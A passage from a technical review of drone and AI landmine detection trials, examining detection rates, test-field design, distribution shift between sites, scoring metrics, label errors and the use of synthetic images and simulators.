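| Team 7: cameras and magnetometer | 10 (71%) | 7 (54%) | 11 (61%) | 6 (67%) | 17 (63%) |
| Team 4: cameras only | 8 (57%) | 8 (62%) | 14 (78%) | 2 (22%) | 16 (59%) |

The totals differ by one item, so a single detection rate would hide that the teams missed quite different things. Team 4 missed seven of the nine buried items, and team 7 missed seven of the 18 on the surface. An authority looking for scattered mines in a meadow would prefer team 4, and one expecting old buried shells would prefer team 7.

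Among the other teams, team 5 used cameras, magnetometers and the induction sensor, and found 50% of the metal items and 44% of the buried items. Team 3 relied on visual sensors and found about 54% of the plastic items. Together, the seven systems found every surface item and 60% of the buried ones. None could reliably detect buried plastic mines such as the PMN-2, an antipersonnel mine common in Ukraine.

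Crowther and Shepel call the best detection rates high and conclude that the technology could make clearance more efficient by directing it to the right places. The results support that use, but not using a drone to declare ground safe, because even the best team left about ten of 27 items unreported. With so few items, finding 17 out of 27 is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 42% to 81%.

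Four of the seven teams never scanned the second area because of faulty equipment, high winds and sudden closures of Ukrainian airspace. One flight ban lasted a whole day. One of the remaining teams found the only PFM-1, a small scatterable antipersonnel mine, in the 5.75 hectares by combining its sensors with AI object recognition. But an evaluator who compares only completed flights will overstate what a clearance operator can expect, because the operator also has to plan for days when flying is impossible. The missing flights also left less data on false alarms, which the organisers had designed the second area partly to measure on ground with few targets.

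These figures are now a historical baseline, since the teams have had more than two years to improve their software since the trial. But the sensors' physical limits have not changed, and a more recent comparison in Oklahoma measured them in more detail.

### What the sensors can register in Oklahoma

In March 2023 the Demining Research Community, an American non-profit organisation, and Oklahoma State University built a seeded field on the university's explosives range. They moved it to a permanent site that June, after a first round of surveys. In *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research*, Baur, Steinberg and colleagues count 143 items in 250 m², including landmines, grenades, submunitions, improvised bombs, scrap and empty control holes. The layout lets researchers test one variable at a time. For example, five nearly identical hand grenades lie on the surface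 and at depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm, so researchers can see how quickly each sensor's signal fades with depth.

*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) analysed 34 datasets collected with nine sensing methods at a seeded site. Six of the methods produce images or maps of the surface: colour, thermal, multispectral and hyperspectral cameras, laser scanning and synthetic aperture radar. The other three are magnetometry, ground-penetrating radar and electromagnetic induction, which metal detectors use.

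Ordinary colour images worked best for targets on the surface, 94.8% of which were visible. Below ground, handheld induction sensors and magnetometers detected more than 95% of items containing iron but under 10% of plastic ordnance. Only ground-penetrating radar could detect buried plastic targets. It detected 55.6% of them from a cart pushed along the ground and 18.2% from a drone at current flying heights. A drone survey using every sensor in the comparison would therefore miss most buried plastic mines, however good the software interpreting the data.

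The study rates visibility with an index called AIU, for anomaly, identifiable anomaly and unique identifiable anomaly. An anomaly is a place where the data differ from the surrounding ground, an identifiable anomaly is easier to recognise as a particular object, and a unique identifiable anomaly is hard to confuse with anything else. In the colour images, 45.4% of the targets reached the top grade. If this percentage and the 94.8% refer to the same targets, about half of them were visible but might have been mistaken for a stone, a tin or some other object.

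The 94.8% figure therefore measures how much information the images contain, not the detection rate of an AI system. Someone with a map of the field can check whether a target is visible at each recorded position, whereas a detector has to search the whole image without a map and select which of thousands of odd shapes to report. The detectors that Lekhak and colleagues tested, for example, missed mines that people had seen and labeled. The index also involves no alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure how many harmless objects a detector would report along with the mines.

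The share of targets visible in the sensor data limits the share that software can find. A detector that recognised nine out of ten visible targets would find about 85% of the surface targets in these colour images and, using drone radar, about 16% of the buried plastic ones. Some of the percentages may also be based on few targets. The drone's 18.2% could represent as few as two targets out of 11, and the cart's 55.6% as few as five out of nine. With samples that small, the cart's advantage over the drone would be quite uncertain.

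### Fresh soil and buried clues

Under the Ukrainian range's rules, UNDP's organisers could plant their items only the day before testing began. Crowther and Shepel think the freshly turned earth and dead plants probably made even some buried items easy to see. This may explain how a team with only cameras found two buried items, although some objects in the field were only partly covered. The team deserved credit for noticing disturbed soil, which is a clue to a recently laid mine, but rain and new growth will remove most signs of digging within a year.

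Ageing the field before use solves much of this problem. Crowther and Shepel recommend waiting a week, a month or longer, while the international dog standard sets a minimum of three months. The British Ministry of Defence (2019) also requires buried mines to weather before a dog training area is suitable. Dogs also need the delay because the release of explosive odour through the soil changes with time. Ageing doesn't remove every artificial smell, however. GICHD notes that organisers usually remove the detonators from test mines for safety, which can let explosive odour leak out more freely than from a complete mine.

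Control holes, which are dug and refilled without burying anything, show whether a detector is responding to the mine or to the digging. At Oklahoma, the researchers dug them to various depths. If a system reports the empty holes as often as the mined ones, its score in that field depends on disturbed soil and will probably fall as the ground settles.

Mines can also move while a field ages. GICHD advises checking every target's position against the records at least once a year, preferably after the heaviest rain or snow. Organisers of dog tests put a small piece of metal under each plastic mine so that they can find it again. Lebanon's rules limit the piece to 15 grams and recommend burying others where there is no mine, so that the dogs don't learn to indicate metal. In a field meant for drones, the metal could ruin the test, because a magnetometer might detect it and be credited with finding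 a plastic mine. The Oklahoma researchers marked their mines with wooden ice-lolly sticks to avoid interfering with magnetic surveys. However, a low-flying camera might photograph the sticks, and image-recognition software trained there could learn to look for them.

### Scrap and crowded fields

The UNDP range was full of metal debris, which made it hard to calculate the false-alarm rate. When a magnetometer gives a signal where nobody planted a mine, the organisers need to know whether it reacted to an old shell fragment, a magnetic patch of soil or nothing. Crowther and Shepel recommend mapping the metal and describing the soil before planting anything, then walking the range to record scrap on the surface.

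Real minefields along old trench lines are full of scrap, so removing all of it from a test field would make scoring easy but the test unrealistic. The first Oklahoma site was littered with small metal fragments, while the permanent one has very few. The permanent site's planners included ten known pieces of clutter, among them mobile phones, aluminium cans and a copper pipe, so researchers can check whether a sensor distinguishes them from munitions. Ten pieces can show which kinds of clutter a sensor mistakes for munitions, but they are too few to estimate how many false alarms it would produce on a battlefield.

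Planting targets close together saves money but inflates the share of a detector's reports that are correct. The Oklahoma field has one item or control hole for every 1.75 m². The two UNDP areas had one item per 530 m² and one per 9,600 m², compared with the worldwide average of about one mine per 1,400 m² of cleared land. The invented detector from the first section finds 80% of mines and raises 51 false alarms per hectare. More than 98% of its reports would be correct at the Oklahoma density, compared with 23% in the first UNDP area and 1.6% in the second.

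The rule for counting hits also stops working when targets are close together. Evaluators normally accept a report that falls within a set distance of a target, such as 1 m in tests of dogs. The Oklahoma grid has rows 1 m apart and columns 2 m apart, so about 96% of the ground lies within 1 m of a planting position. A system that scattered reports at random would appear to find almost everything. In a dog test with seven targets in 400 m², about 5% of the ground is within 1 m of a target.

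The magnetic signals of neighbouring objects can also merge. The Oklahoma team reduced this by placing small 3D-printed items and empty spaces between the larger metal ones. For an approval test, it makes more sense to estimate recall in a moderately dense area and count false alarms per hectare in a large, almost empty one. UNDP laid out its field this way, but few teams managed to fly over the empty part.

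### Replicas and real munitions

Deminers can safely plant replicas anywhere, but a replica has to match the real mine in whatever property the sensor measures. A printed shell of the right shape and colour may be adequate for testing a camera. But it may warm and cool at a different rate from a mine filled with explosive, which affects thermal readings, and it won't have the magnetic signature of a steel spring or firing pin.

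In early 2026, British Army engineers spent several weeks testing an AI drone system in Essex on dozens of replica mines and other ordnance. Army Recognition's *British Army Tests AI Drone for Landmine Detection* (2026) reports that the software could be retrained quickly for new threats and environments, but gives no detection rates. Quick retraining helps an army whose opponents keep changing their mines, but it doesn't show how many mines the retrained software would miss. Measuring that would require a later test with objects that the developers had not used for retraining.

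UNDP avoided the problem by using only real munitions without explosive. The international dog standard goes further and gives preference to targets recovered from the field, which have already aged, rusted and absorbed local smells. Organisers who can't obtain enough real items can plant printed copies among them, as the Oklahoma researchers did. If a sensor scores much better on the copies, its results on copies elsewhere need to be lowered accordingly.

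### Developers who know where the mines are

Kuru, Sujit and colleagues tested Maggy, a small drone with a magnetometer, in their own university's field in northern England (*Intelligent, automated, rapid, and safe landmine, improvised explosive device and unexploded ordnance*, 2025). They had already surveyed the field with a larger drone, which found 21 of 25 buried mines and produced a magnetic map. Maggy then flew along previously recorded waypoints and found 24 of the 25, missing one that contained little metal and was buried half a metre deep. At a second field, in Latvia, short battery life limited the drone to a few straight lines over known targets, and it registered all nine.

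This test was a reasonable way to find out whether a lighter drone flying closer to the ground gets a stronger signal, and Kuru and colleagues showed that it does. But the drone didn't have to search unfamiliar ground, and the researchers knew where the signals should appear, so the 96% and 100% figures can't be used to estimate the share of mines that Maggy would find in an unknown field. The researchers plan further tests with the Cambodian army in larger mined areas.

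Blind scoring prevents this kind of advantage. People with no connection to the developers plant the targets and keep the map. Each team submits coordinates and a confidence score for every reported target before seeing the map, and can't revise them afterwards. The organisers also have to fix the alarm threshold and the permitted distance from a target in advance, so that teams can't pick the combination that makes their results look best.

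Even a blind field becomes less secret with repeated use. GICHD warns that dogs and handlers who return to the same boxes may learn where the mines are. Developers can also tune their software to those positions without meaning to, if they adjust it after every visit and keep the changes that raised the score. Baur and colleagues published the type, depth and grid position of every item at the Oklahoma site so that anyone could compare sensors. This makes the site valuable for research, but a vendor's score there is weak evidence for approval. Two of the site's founders, Jasper Baur and Gabriel Steinberg, also work for Safe Pro AI, which develops mine-detection software, so an approval test of that company's products would need different people to hold the map of mine positions.

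Crowther and Shepel want Ukraine to have a permanent or semi-permanent test site, with more targets and regular trials. This would solve the problem of fresh soil and spread the cost of real munitions over many tests. To keep the trials blind, the site would need a public section where developers could practise and a closed one where independent staff moved some targets between trials, early enough for the ground to settle again. The closed section should also contain refilled holes from which mines had been removed, or teams would learn that any newly disturbed patch is a target. A single site would still offer only one type of soil and one climate. Baur and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the Oklahoma site, since a sensor's results in silty clay may not carry over to a tropical forest or a desert.

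## How much does accuracy fall at a new site?

A detector that works on silty clay in Oklahoma may do much worse in a Ukrainian meadow, because its developers trained it on pictures of particular ground, taken with a particular camera at a particular time of year. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data they used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Evaluators measure the effect with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from places, seasons, targets or sensors absent from the training data. In a July 2026 comparison of 35 mine detectors trained on Italian pictures, the median detector found 82% of the labelled mines in other Italian pictures but 35% in American ones.

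### What changes between one field and the next

Vegetation has a large effect on accuracy. Baur, Dewey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effect of Vegetation Coverage on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles-Based Object Detection*, ran a detector on drone images of nine kinds of ground. It found 95 of 100 pieces of ordnance on bare dirt, 77 of 100 among patches of grass, 65 of 100 in a field of flowers and 55 of 100 in high vegetation. Plants don't explain every miss, since the detector found only 60 of 75 on gravel, where hardly anything grew taller than 4 cm.

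Accuracy measured in a meadow in March may not hold there in June, because the plants will have grown. Baur's doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025), uses vegetation height and density to estimate recall, so that operators can choose where and when to fly.

Flying higher makes each mine smaller in the picture. A PFM-1, the small winged "butterfly" mine, is about 12 cm wide. With the camera used in *How to Implement Drones and Machine Learning to Reduce Time, Costs…* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2021), it spans about 44 pixels from a height of 10 m, 22 from 20 m and 11 from 40 m. Shadows in ordinary photos can also hide a mine or look like one. Thermal cameras depend on the weather and the time of day instead.

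Old mines look different from new ones. The 2021 detector was trained on PFM-1s in good condition, some of them caked with mud, whereas those left over from the Soviet war in Afghanistan have been outdoors for decades. Its training data also included very few pictures of partly buried mines, and it found one of the 26 half-buried mines in its test. Deliberate camouflage causes a similar problem. Korny, Yoo and Sohn (2026) note in *Polarization-Aware Segmentation for Camouflaged Threat Detection from UAVs* that ordinary cameras often fail to separate a target from its background when the two have the same texture.

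### When old results can be reweighted

Some of these changes affect only how common each kind of target is. Suppose the detector from the vegetation study surveys a district where 80% of the ordnance lies on bare dirt and 20% in high vegetation. If it does as well on each kind of ground as it did in the study, it will find 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87% of the ordnance. In a district with the opposite proportions, it will find 63%. An evaluator can calculate both figures without another flight by reweighting the old results. This means multiplying each result by that kind of target's share at the new site divided by its share in the old data.

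Reweighting fails when the targets look different at the new site. If the high vegetation is yellow and dry instead of green, the 55% may no longer apply, and the calculation would then give a precise but wrong answer. For a mine type that the old data didn't include, the calculation is impossible, because the weight would require dividing by an old share of zero and there is no old result to multiply. Suppose a fifth of the mines in a field are of such a type and the detector finds 90% of the others. The detector's overall recall could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, and only pictures of the new mine, real or simulated, can narrow that range.

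### From Italy to the United States

The July 2026 comparison used SULAND_v2, the corrected version of the public photograph collection from the first section. It consists of 33,771 video frames from a camera on a ground robot, showing inert or replica mines of two plastic types, the PFM-1 and the star-shaped PMA-2. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 configurations of detection software, covering nine families in various sizes, on 34 Italian video sequences. They tested each configuration on six other Italian sequences and ten from the United States. They set every detector's alarm threshold on Italian images, as an operator would have to do before arriving in a new country.

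| Detector | mAP@50, Italy | mAP@50, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.459 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.883 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 0.859 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.764 | 0.361 | 0.978 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 0.540 |

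Comparing the best score in Italy (0.908) with the best in the United States (0.799) understates the loss, because the two scores belong to different detectors. YOLOv12-Small, which scored best in Italy, fell to 0.470 on the American images and missed 60% of the labelled mines in them. RF-DETR-Large's score fell least, but it still missed almost a third. A buyer with only the Italian results would probably have chosen YOLOv12-Small, which is also about 18 times faster.

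All 35 configurations did worse in the United States than in Italy. Each found between 70% and 85% of the labelled mines in the Italian images, but only four found more than half in the American images. Larger versions of the same software didn't reliably do better than smaller ones.

An operator could overlook a fall in accuracy at a new site. D-FINE-XLarge's recall dropped from 76% in Italy to 36% in the United States, while its precision rose from 91% to 98%. A team that checked only the objects the detector reported would find nearly all of them correct and might conclude that it worked better in the United States.

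The American images also inflate precision, because 81% of them show a mine, compared with 27% in the Italian test, which leaves fewer empty frames where a false alarm could occur. If false alarms are equally likely in every frame, RF-DETR-Large's precision of 0.88 would fall to about 0.71 with as many frames per mine as in the Italian test. Precision would be even lower on real land, where mines are far rarer.

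The recall of 0.675 is uncertain. The American part has 3,856 labelled appearances of mines, but they come from only ten sequences. With the intra-cluster correlation of 0.2 used earlier, they would provide about as much information as 50 independent targets. RF-DETR-Large was also the best of 35 on these images, so part of its lead may be luck, and a fair estimate would need data from a third country. Terrain, plants, slope, viewing angle and the colour and size of the replicas all changed together, so this test cannot show which change lowered accuracy.

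### Why 0.799 is not the share of mines found

The score mAP@50 stands for mean average precision at 50% overlap. A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each one a mine type and a confidence score. A box counts as a hit if its mine type is correct and the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

The evaluator sorts all the boxes for one mine type from most to least confident, goes down the list and notes the precision so far at each hit. The average of these values, with a zero for every mine that the detector never found, is the average precision. The mean over all mine types is the mAP. Suppose there are four mines and the list runs hit, hit, false alarm, hit, with the fourth mine missing. The precision values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, so the average precision is 0.69. (Evaluation programs smooth the figures in slightly different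 ways.)

The operator learns of half the mines if the alarm threshold lets through only the first two boxes, and of three quarters if it lets through all four. The average precision is 0.69 either way, because it summarises every possible threshold, while an operator has to use one. RF-DETR-Large had an average precision of 0.799, but at the threshold set in Italy it found 67.5% of the labelled mines. A lower threshold would probably have found more, with more false alarms. Lekhak and colleagues recommend that operators choose the threshold according to the risk and check how many false alarms to expect per surveyed area before using such a detector in the field.

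The scoring is stricter than fieldwork requires in two respects. If the software labels a PFM-1 as a PMA-2, the scoring counts a miss and a false alarm, although the detection would still alert a deminer. The scoring also treats every frame separately, whereas an analyst needs only one correct box to notice a mine that appears in 40 consecutive frames. The share of physical mines that RF-DETR-Large missed may therefore be well below 32.5%. It could also be close to that figure, if the misses were mostly mines that a bush or a shadow hid in every frame. Counting by mine as well as by frame would show how many mines the model missed.

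### How wrong labels distorted the scores

Before running the comparison, Lekhak and colleagues checked the original labels frame by frame. Some boxes stayed in place after the mine had left the picture, and some mines had no box until several frames after they came into view. The researchers scored the old Italian labels against the corrected ones, treating the old labels as a detector's output, and found 62% precision and 51% recall. Many of the old boxes were in roughly the right place but were too large or too imprecisely placed to count as hits.

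An evaluator using the old labels would have marked many correct detections as errors. The researchers used the corrected labels to train five sizes of YOLOv8, an older family of detectors. The detectors' mean mAP@50 on the Italian test was 87.5% when scored against the corrected labels and 43.0% when the same detections were scored against the old ones.

As mentioned in the first section, the code numbers in the American images were swapped, so a detector that found and named a mine correctly got no credit. Correcting only the codes raised the mean score of detectors trained on the old labels from 10.1% to 35.0%.

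With the original labels throughout, YOLOv8's score seemed to fall from 69.4% in Italy to 10.1% in the United States. With the corrected labels, it fell from 87.5% to 42.9%. The label errors had exaggerated the loss at the new site, but it was still about 45 points after correction.

In nine of the Italian sequences, the mines had white stickers, flags or other markers on or near them. Lekhak and colleagues redrew the bounding boxes to enclose only the mine, but the markers are still in the images, so a detector may have learned to associate mines with markers that won't be there in a real minefield.

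### The Binghamton study and its predecessors

Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, found an even steeper fall. The Binghamton University researchers collected more than 5,800 pictures of an inert PFM-1 on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and plant litter, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*. On validation images, which developers use to compare versions of a model during training, several variants had a precision of 78–91% and a recall of 76–88%. On new pictures the researchers took in other places with other cameras, precision was 74–80%, but recall was only 14–24%.

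*AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives separate test results for the two main models. The developers trained one on mine pictures alone and the other on mine pictures plus COCO, a large public collection of photos of everyday objects.

| Training pictures | Precision, familiar test | Recall, familiar test | Precision, new images | Recall, new images |
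|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines only | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
| Mines and everyday objects | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

For every 100 mines, the mines-only model found 93 in the familiar test and raised about 70 false alarms. In the new images, it found 24 and raised about eight. As with D-FINE-XLarge, a larger share of its reports were correct in the new images, but it missed far more mines.

Binghamton University (2026) presents the method as a first pass to determine whether a place might be hazardous, and low recall is less damaging for that purpose. One PFM-1 cassette scatters 72 mines. If misses were independent, even a detector with 14% recall would almost certainly report at least one mine, which is enough to justify a closer survey. But if tall grass covers the whole area, it may hide all 72 from the detector, and a lack of detections would be no evidence that the ground is safe.

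The Binghamton team also compared the inert mine with 3D-printed replicas. The detector scored between 75% and 80% on precision, recall and mAP for the replicas, and between 60% and 70% for the inert mine. These figures must come from different images or settings than the overall recall of 14–24%, because a detector that finds at least 60% of each kind must find at least 60% of both together. The researchers suggest that the scores differed because the paint didn't match perfectly, or because the detector had learned to recognise a Cyrillic letter cut into the inert mine to mark it as a training device. The letter is a poor explanation, since a detector that relied on it should have done better on the inert mine. Having it in training images is still risky, because live mines don't carry it and a detector that relied on it could miss them.

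Researchers at the same university had seen a similar fall six years earlier. *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) used images from seven drone flights. The detector scored 99.3% when trained on a random 70% of the images and tested on the rest. It scored 71.5% when trained on six flights and tested on the seventh, a flight over rubble two years before the others. A random split puts images from the same flight, with the same ground and light, in both the training and test sets, so it mostly measures how well the detector works in conditions it was trained on.

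Both figures are mean average precision, calculated over PFM-1 mines and the metal casings that scatter them, so neither is the share of mines found. The researchers called both "testing accuracy" in the paper's abstract and a year later described 71.5% as a rate of successful detection.

An average over several kinds of target can hide a fall in accuracy for one of them. In their 2021 paper, Baur and colleagues reported F1, a combined score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. F1 for mines fell from 0.95 with a random split to 0.86 with a whole site withheld, but F1 for casings rose from 0.89 to 0.98, so the mean stayed at 0.92.

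Thomas Pingel, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told Rock-Torcivia that this is a wider problem in computer vision. Medical imaging has it too. Rock-Torcivia cites a 2019 review in which only 6% of AI papers included a test on external data, and another review in which 81% of 86 radiology algorithms were less accurate on such data.

### When a ranking score of 0.998 means little

Another common summary score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), can look nearly perfect even when most alarms are false. In mine detection from images, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel showing a mine gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

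Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, tested detection methods on a hyperspectral drone image with 272 narrow bands of colour. Of its about 5.9 million pixels, 248 showed one of seven PFM-1 mines. A statistical method called ACE reached an AUC of 0.998, which means that, on average, 0.2% of the background, or nearly 12,000 pixels, ranked above a mine pixel. ACE's average precision was only 0.163. Another method, the matched filter, had an AUC of 0.994 and an average precision of 0.043.

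The 12,000 pixels represent fewer than 12,000 places to dig, because each covers little more than a square centimetre and many of the false alarms came from a few other objects, including the markers that surveyors had laid out to position the images. When the researchers cropped the image to the area around the PFM-1s, they removed most of this clutter and ACE's average precision rose to 0.744. Its AUC only changed from 0.998 to 0.997, so it was almost unaffected by the clutter that a clearance team would have to deal with.

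AUC and average precision can rank detectors differently. On the part of the image reserved for testing, ACE had the higher AUC (0.989, against 0.982 for a small neural network), but the network had the higher average precision (0.814 against 0.691). That part contained only two mines, far too few to choose between the methods.

### What to test again after retraining

Retraining a detector with better data can make it less accurate at a new site. When Lekhak and colleagues replaced the old Italian training labels with corrected ones, the smallest version of YOLOv8 improved from 60.1% to 84.7% on the Italian test. On the American images, scored with the same corrected labels, it fell from 36.6% to 30.7%. The four larger versions improved in both countries. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance, but a buyer who saw only the Italian results would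 not have known that the smallest version did worse on the American images.

Some of the evidence about the old version remains valid after retraining.

| Evidence about the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Recorded positions and corrected labels of test mines | Still usable, unless developers used those images or that site for retraining |
| Share of mines visible in the images | Still valid for the same camera, height and season |
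| Area covered by each flight, accuracy of positions | Still valid if the drone and procedure are unchanged |
| Recall and false alarms per hectare | Must be measured again, separately for each mine type and kind of ground |
| Alarm threshold | Must be set again, because confidence scores may have changed |
| Performance of human analysts | Needs at least a partial retest, because they will see different reports |

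Measuring recall again takes little work if the developer kept the test images, but the developer has to run the old and new versions on the same images and score them with the same measure. Baur and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than tripling their training data had raised accuracy from 71.5% to 91.8%. The first figure was a mean average precision on one withheld flight, and the second appears to be a mean F1 score on a different test, so the difference doesn't measure the improvement.

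Users also need to know which mines the old version found but the new one misses. If the old version found 80 of 100 test mines and the new one finds 85, the new one may have gained 11 and lost six. If those six are all of one type, a team working where that type is common may be better off with the old version.

If developers retrain a detector on pictures from the new site, they need another site to estimate how it will do elsewhere. In each new area, operators can at least run a small check for a severe loss of recall. For example, they could place ten inert mines of the expected types at scattered points and require the detector to find at least eight. If misses are independent, a detector with a recall of 85% will pass 82% of the time. A detector whose recall has fallen to 40%, like that of YOLOv12-Small in the United States, will pass only about 1% of the time. The check is too small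 to catch moderate losses reliably, since a detector with RF-DETR-Large's recall of 67.5% would still pass nearly a third of the time.

With each update, the developer should state what changed, which places, seasons and mine types the training pictures cover, and which conditions nobody has tested. Operators should also run the new version on stored images of land that the old version helped to cancel. A new detection there may be a false alarm or the first evidence of a mine that the old version missed.

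## Can synthetic images or the system's own confidence make up for missing data?

When no photographs of a mine exist, synthetic images are one possible substitute. In November 2026, researchers replaced half of the real images in the training sets of two mine detectors with computer-rendered ones, and each detector's score on real images fell by less than three percentage points. When they used only rendered images, the scores fell by half or more. Another possible way to compensate for missing data is to estimate how uncertain the detector is about each result, which helps operators choose which results a person should check.

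### What AMLID covers

The real images in that experiment came from *AMLID*, a public collection. To build it, Gallagher and Oughton (2025) photographed 21 types of inert mine from a drone at a controlled site in Kansas. They flew in January and May, at three times of day and at four heights from 5 to 20 m. The drone carried an ordinary colour camera and a thermal one, and they blended each pair of pictures in eleven proportions, from pure colour to pure thermal.

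AMLID is well suited to measuring the effect of height, light or season because the mines and the site stayed the same. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) found that detectors trained on a mixture of seasons and times of day did 1.8–9.6% better than those trained on a single season. They also found that detection accuracy was 61.9% for anti-tank mines but 19.2% for antipersonnel mines, which are much smaller.

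Every mine in AMLID lay on the surface, so the dataset provides no evidence about buried mines. It also provides none about other kinds of soil. The annotators labelled only the mines visible in each frame, so a mine they couldn't see doesn't count as a miss. The collection is also less varied than its 12,078 images suggest. All the image counts are multiples of eleven, which would be expected if each view appears in eleven blends. That would leave 978 different views for training and 120 for testing.

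### Replacing real images with rendered ones

In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) used the 3D graphics program Blender to build virtual scenes with models of 21 mines on flat ground, and calculated a thermal image for each scene. They trained two detectors, YOLOv11 and RF-DETR, on sixteen mixtures of real and synthetic images. Fifteen of the mixtures had 10,756 images each, so those fifteen differed only in composition. They tested all 32 resulting detectors on the same 1,320 real images, which were held out of training.

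When trained only on real images, RF-DETR had an mAP@50 of 73.1% and YOLOv11 had one of 71.4%. Their scores fell by 3.3 and 7.2 points, respectively, when 70% of the training images were rendered, and to 36.5% and 23.0% when all of them were. This table gives the average mAP@50 of the two detectors, in per cent.

| Training images | Anti-tank mines | Antipersonnel mines | All mines from 5 m | All mines from 20 m |
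|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 92.8 | 48.3 | 85.7 | 59.7 |
| Half rendered | 90.5 | 46.8 | 84.1 | 58.3 |
| 70% rendered | 88.3 | 42.0 | 82.9 | 54.5 |
| Rendered only | 50.6 | 6.9 | 51.8 | 10.5 |
| All real plus all synthetic | 93.2 | 50.3 | 84.8 | 61.6 |

Adding every synthetic image to the full real set raised the score for antipersonnel mines, which are the hardest to find, by only two points. The same addition raised YOLOv11's overall score to 76.3% but lowered RF-DETR's to 69.8%, so a developer can't assume that more synthetic data will help.

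Replacing half of the images probably left nearly all of the 978 real views in the set in some form, because Li and colleagues drew the images at random, apparently without keeping the eleven blends of each view together. The chance that a random half leaves out all eleven blends of a particular view is about one in 2,000. Even with 70% rendered images, about 98% of the views would have stayed. The experiment therefore shows that developers can do without many near-duplicates, but it's weak evidence that they could have done half as much flying. A stricter test would remove whole flights or mine types and measure how well rendered images replace them. The test images also came from the Kansas site, so the results don't show whether rendering reduces the loss of accuracy at new sites.

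More realistic images didn't produce better detectors. Li and colleagues also altered the rendered scenes with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to change images and another to distinguish them from real ones. The average statistical distance from the real images, based on brightness, colour and edges, fell from 32 to 5.7. Yet detectors trained only on the altered scenes had the lowest scores, 23.0% and 14.1%. When the researchers processed real photographs in the same way and replaced half of the training set with them, accuracy fell only slightly. But this doesn't reduce fieldwork, because every processed image starts as a real photograph.

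Luck may also have affected the scores. RF-DETR scored about 56% when 30% or 50% of its training images were altered renderings, but 70.7% when 70% were. Li and colleagues say this is probably a training artefact. Each score comes from one trained detector, so repeated training runs are needed to confirm differences of two or three points.

### Testing in a simulator

Testing a detector on real images can reveal the harm done by misleading rendered training images. If the test images are rendered too, an error in the rendering can make a poor detector look good, and the test results won't show it. The virtual scenes in the November experiment had no rocks, debris, steep slopes or disturbed soil, and the mines had no worn paint, rust or dirt. A detector that misses rusty mines could therefore pass every test on these scenes.

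Suppose leaf litter covers a tenth of the mines in a district, and a detector misses all of those but finds 95% of the others. Its true recall is 85.5%. A test on a million simulated mines without leaf litter would give a recall of 95%, with a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points. Simulating more mines the same way would narrow that margin, but the estimate would still be 9.5 percentage points too high.

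Paired trials can correct part of such an error. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms on real tasks and on simulated copies of the same tasks, then used the average difference to correct a much larger number of simulated trials. In the leaf-litter example, if the detector found 95 of 100 mines in simulation but only 86 of the same 100 on real ground, an evaluator would lower the simulated recall by nine percentage points. The method gives valid confidence intervals if the real trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest, but it reduced the number of real trials needed by only about 20–25%. If none of the real trials includes leaf litter, the correction won't account for its effect.

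Simulators are better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) introduced a method that searches for the most likely path to a failure, and applied it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. An algorithm controls disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and learns by trial and error. It receives a reward when the system fails, and a larger one if the disturbances were more probable. For a demining robot, the search might find that a small positioning error followed by a sharp turn puts a wheel on a mine that the robot had mapped correctly. Engineers could fix that fault before sending the robot into a minefield. A variant of the method searches for failures that occur in one version of a system but not in another, which would be useful after an update.

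Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that if the search has found the most likely failure, no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of each failure but not their total. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, ten thousand others nearly as likely would bring the total close to 1%. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore treats estimating the failure rate as a separate problem. Searches for failures also tend to settle on a single one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

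Engineers still have to check simulation results in the real world. Drone simulators usually rely on general models rather than detailed models of a particular aircraft, according to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025). In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), researchers flew real small drones to try to reproduce six faults they had found in simulation. They reproduced four, and the other two came from differences between the simulator and the real drones in how they handled flight boundaries and emergencies.

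### Monte Carlo dropout

A neural network normally gives a confidence score with each answer, but the score can be high even when the answer is wrong. Monte Carlo dropout estimates confidence another way, by measuring how much the answer changes when random parts of the network are switched off.

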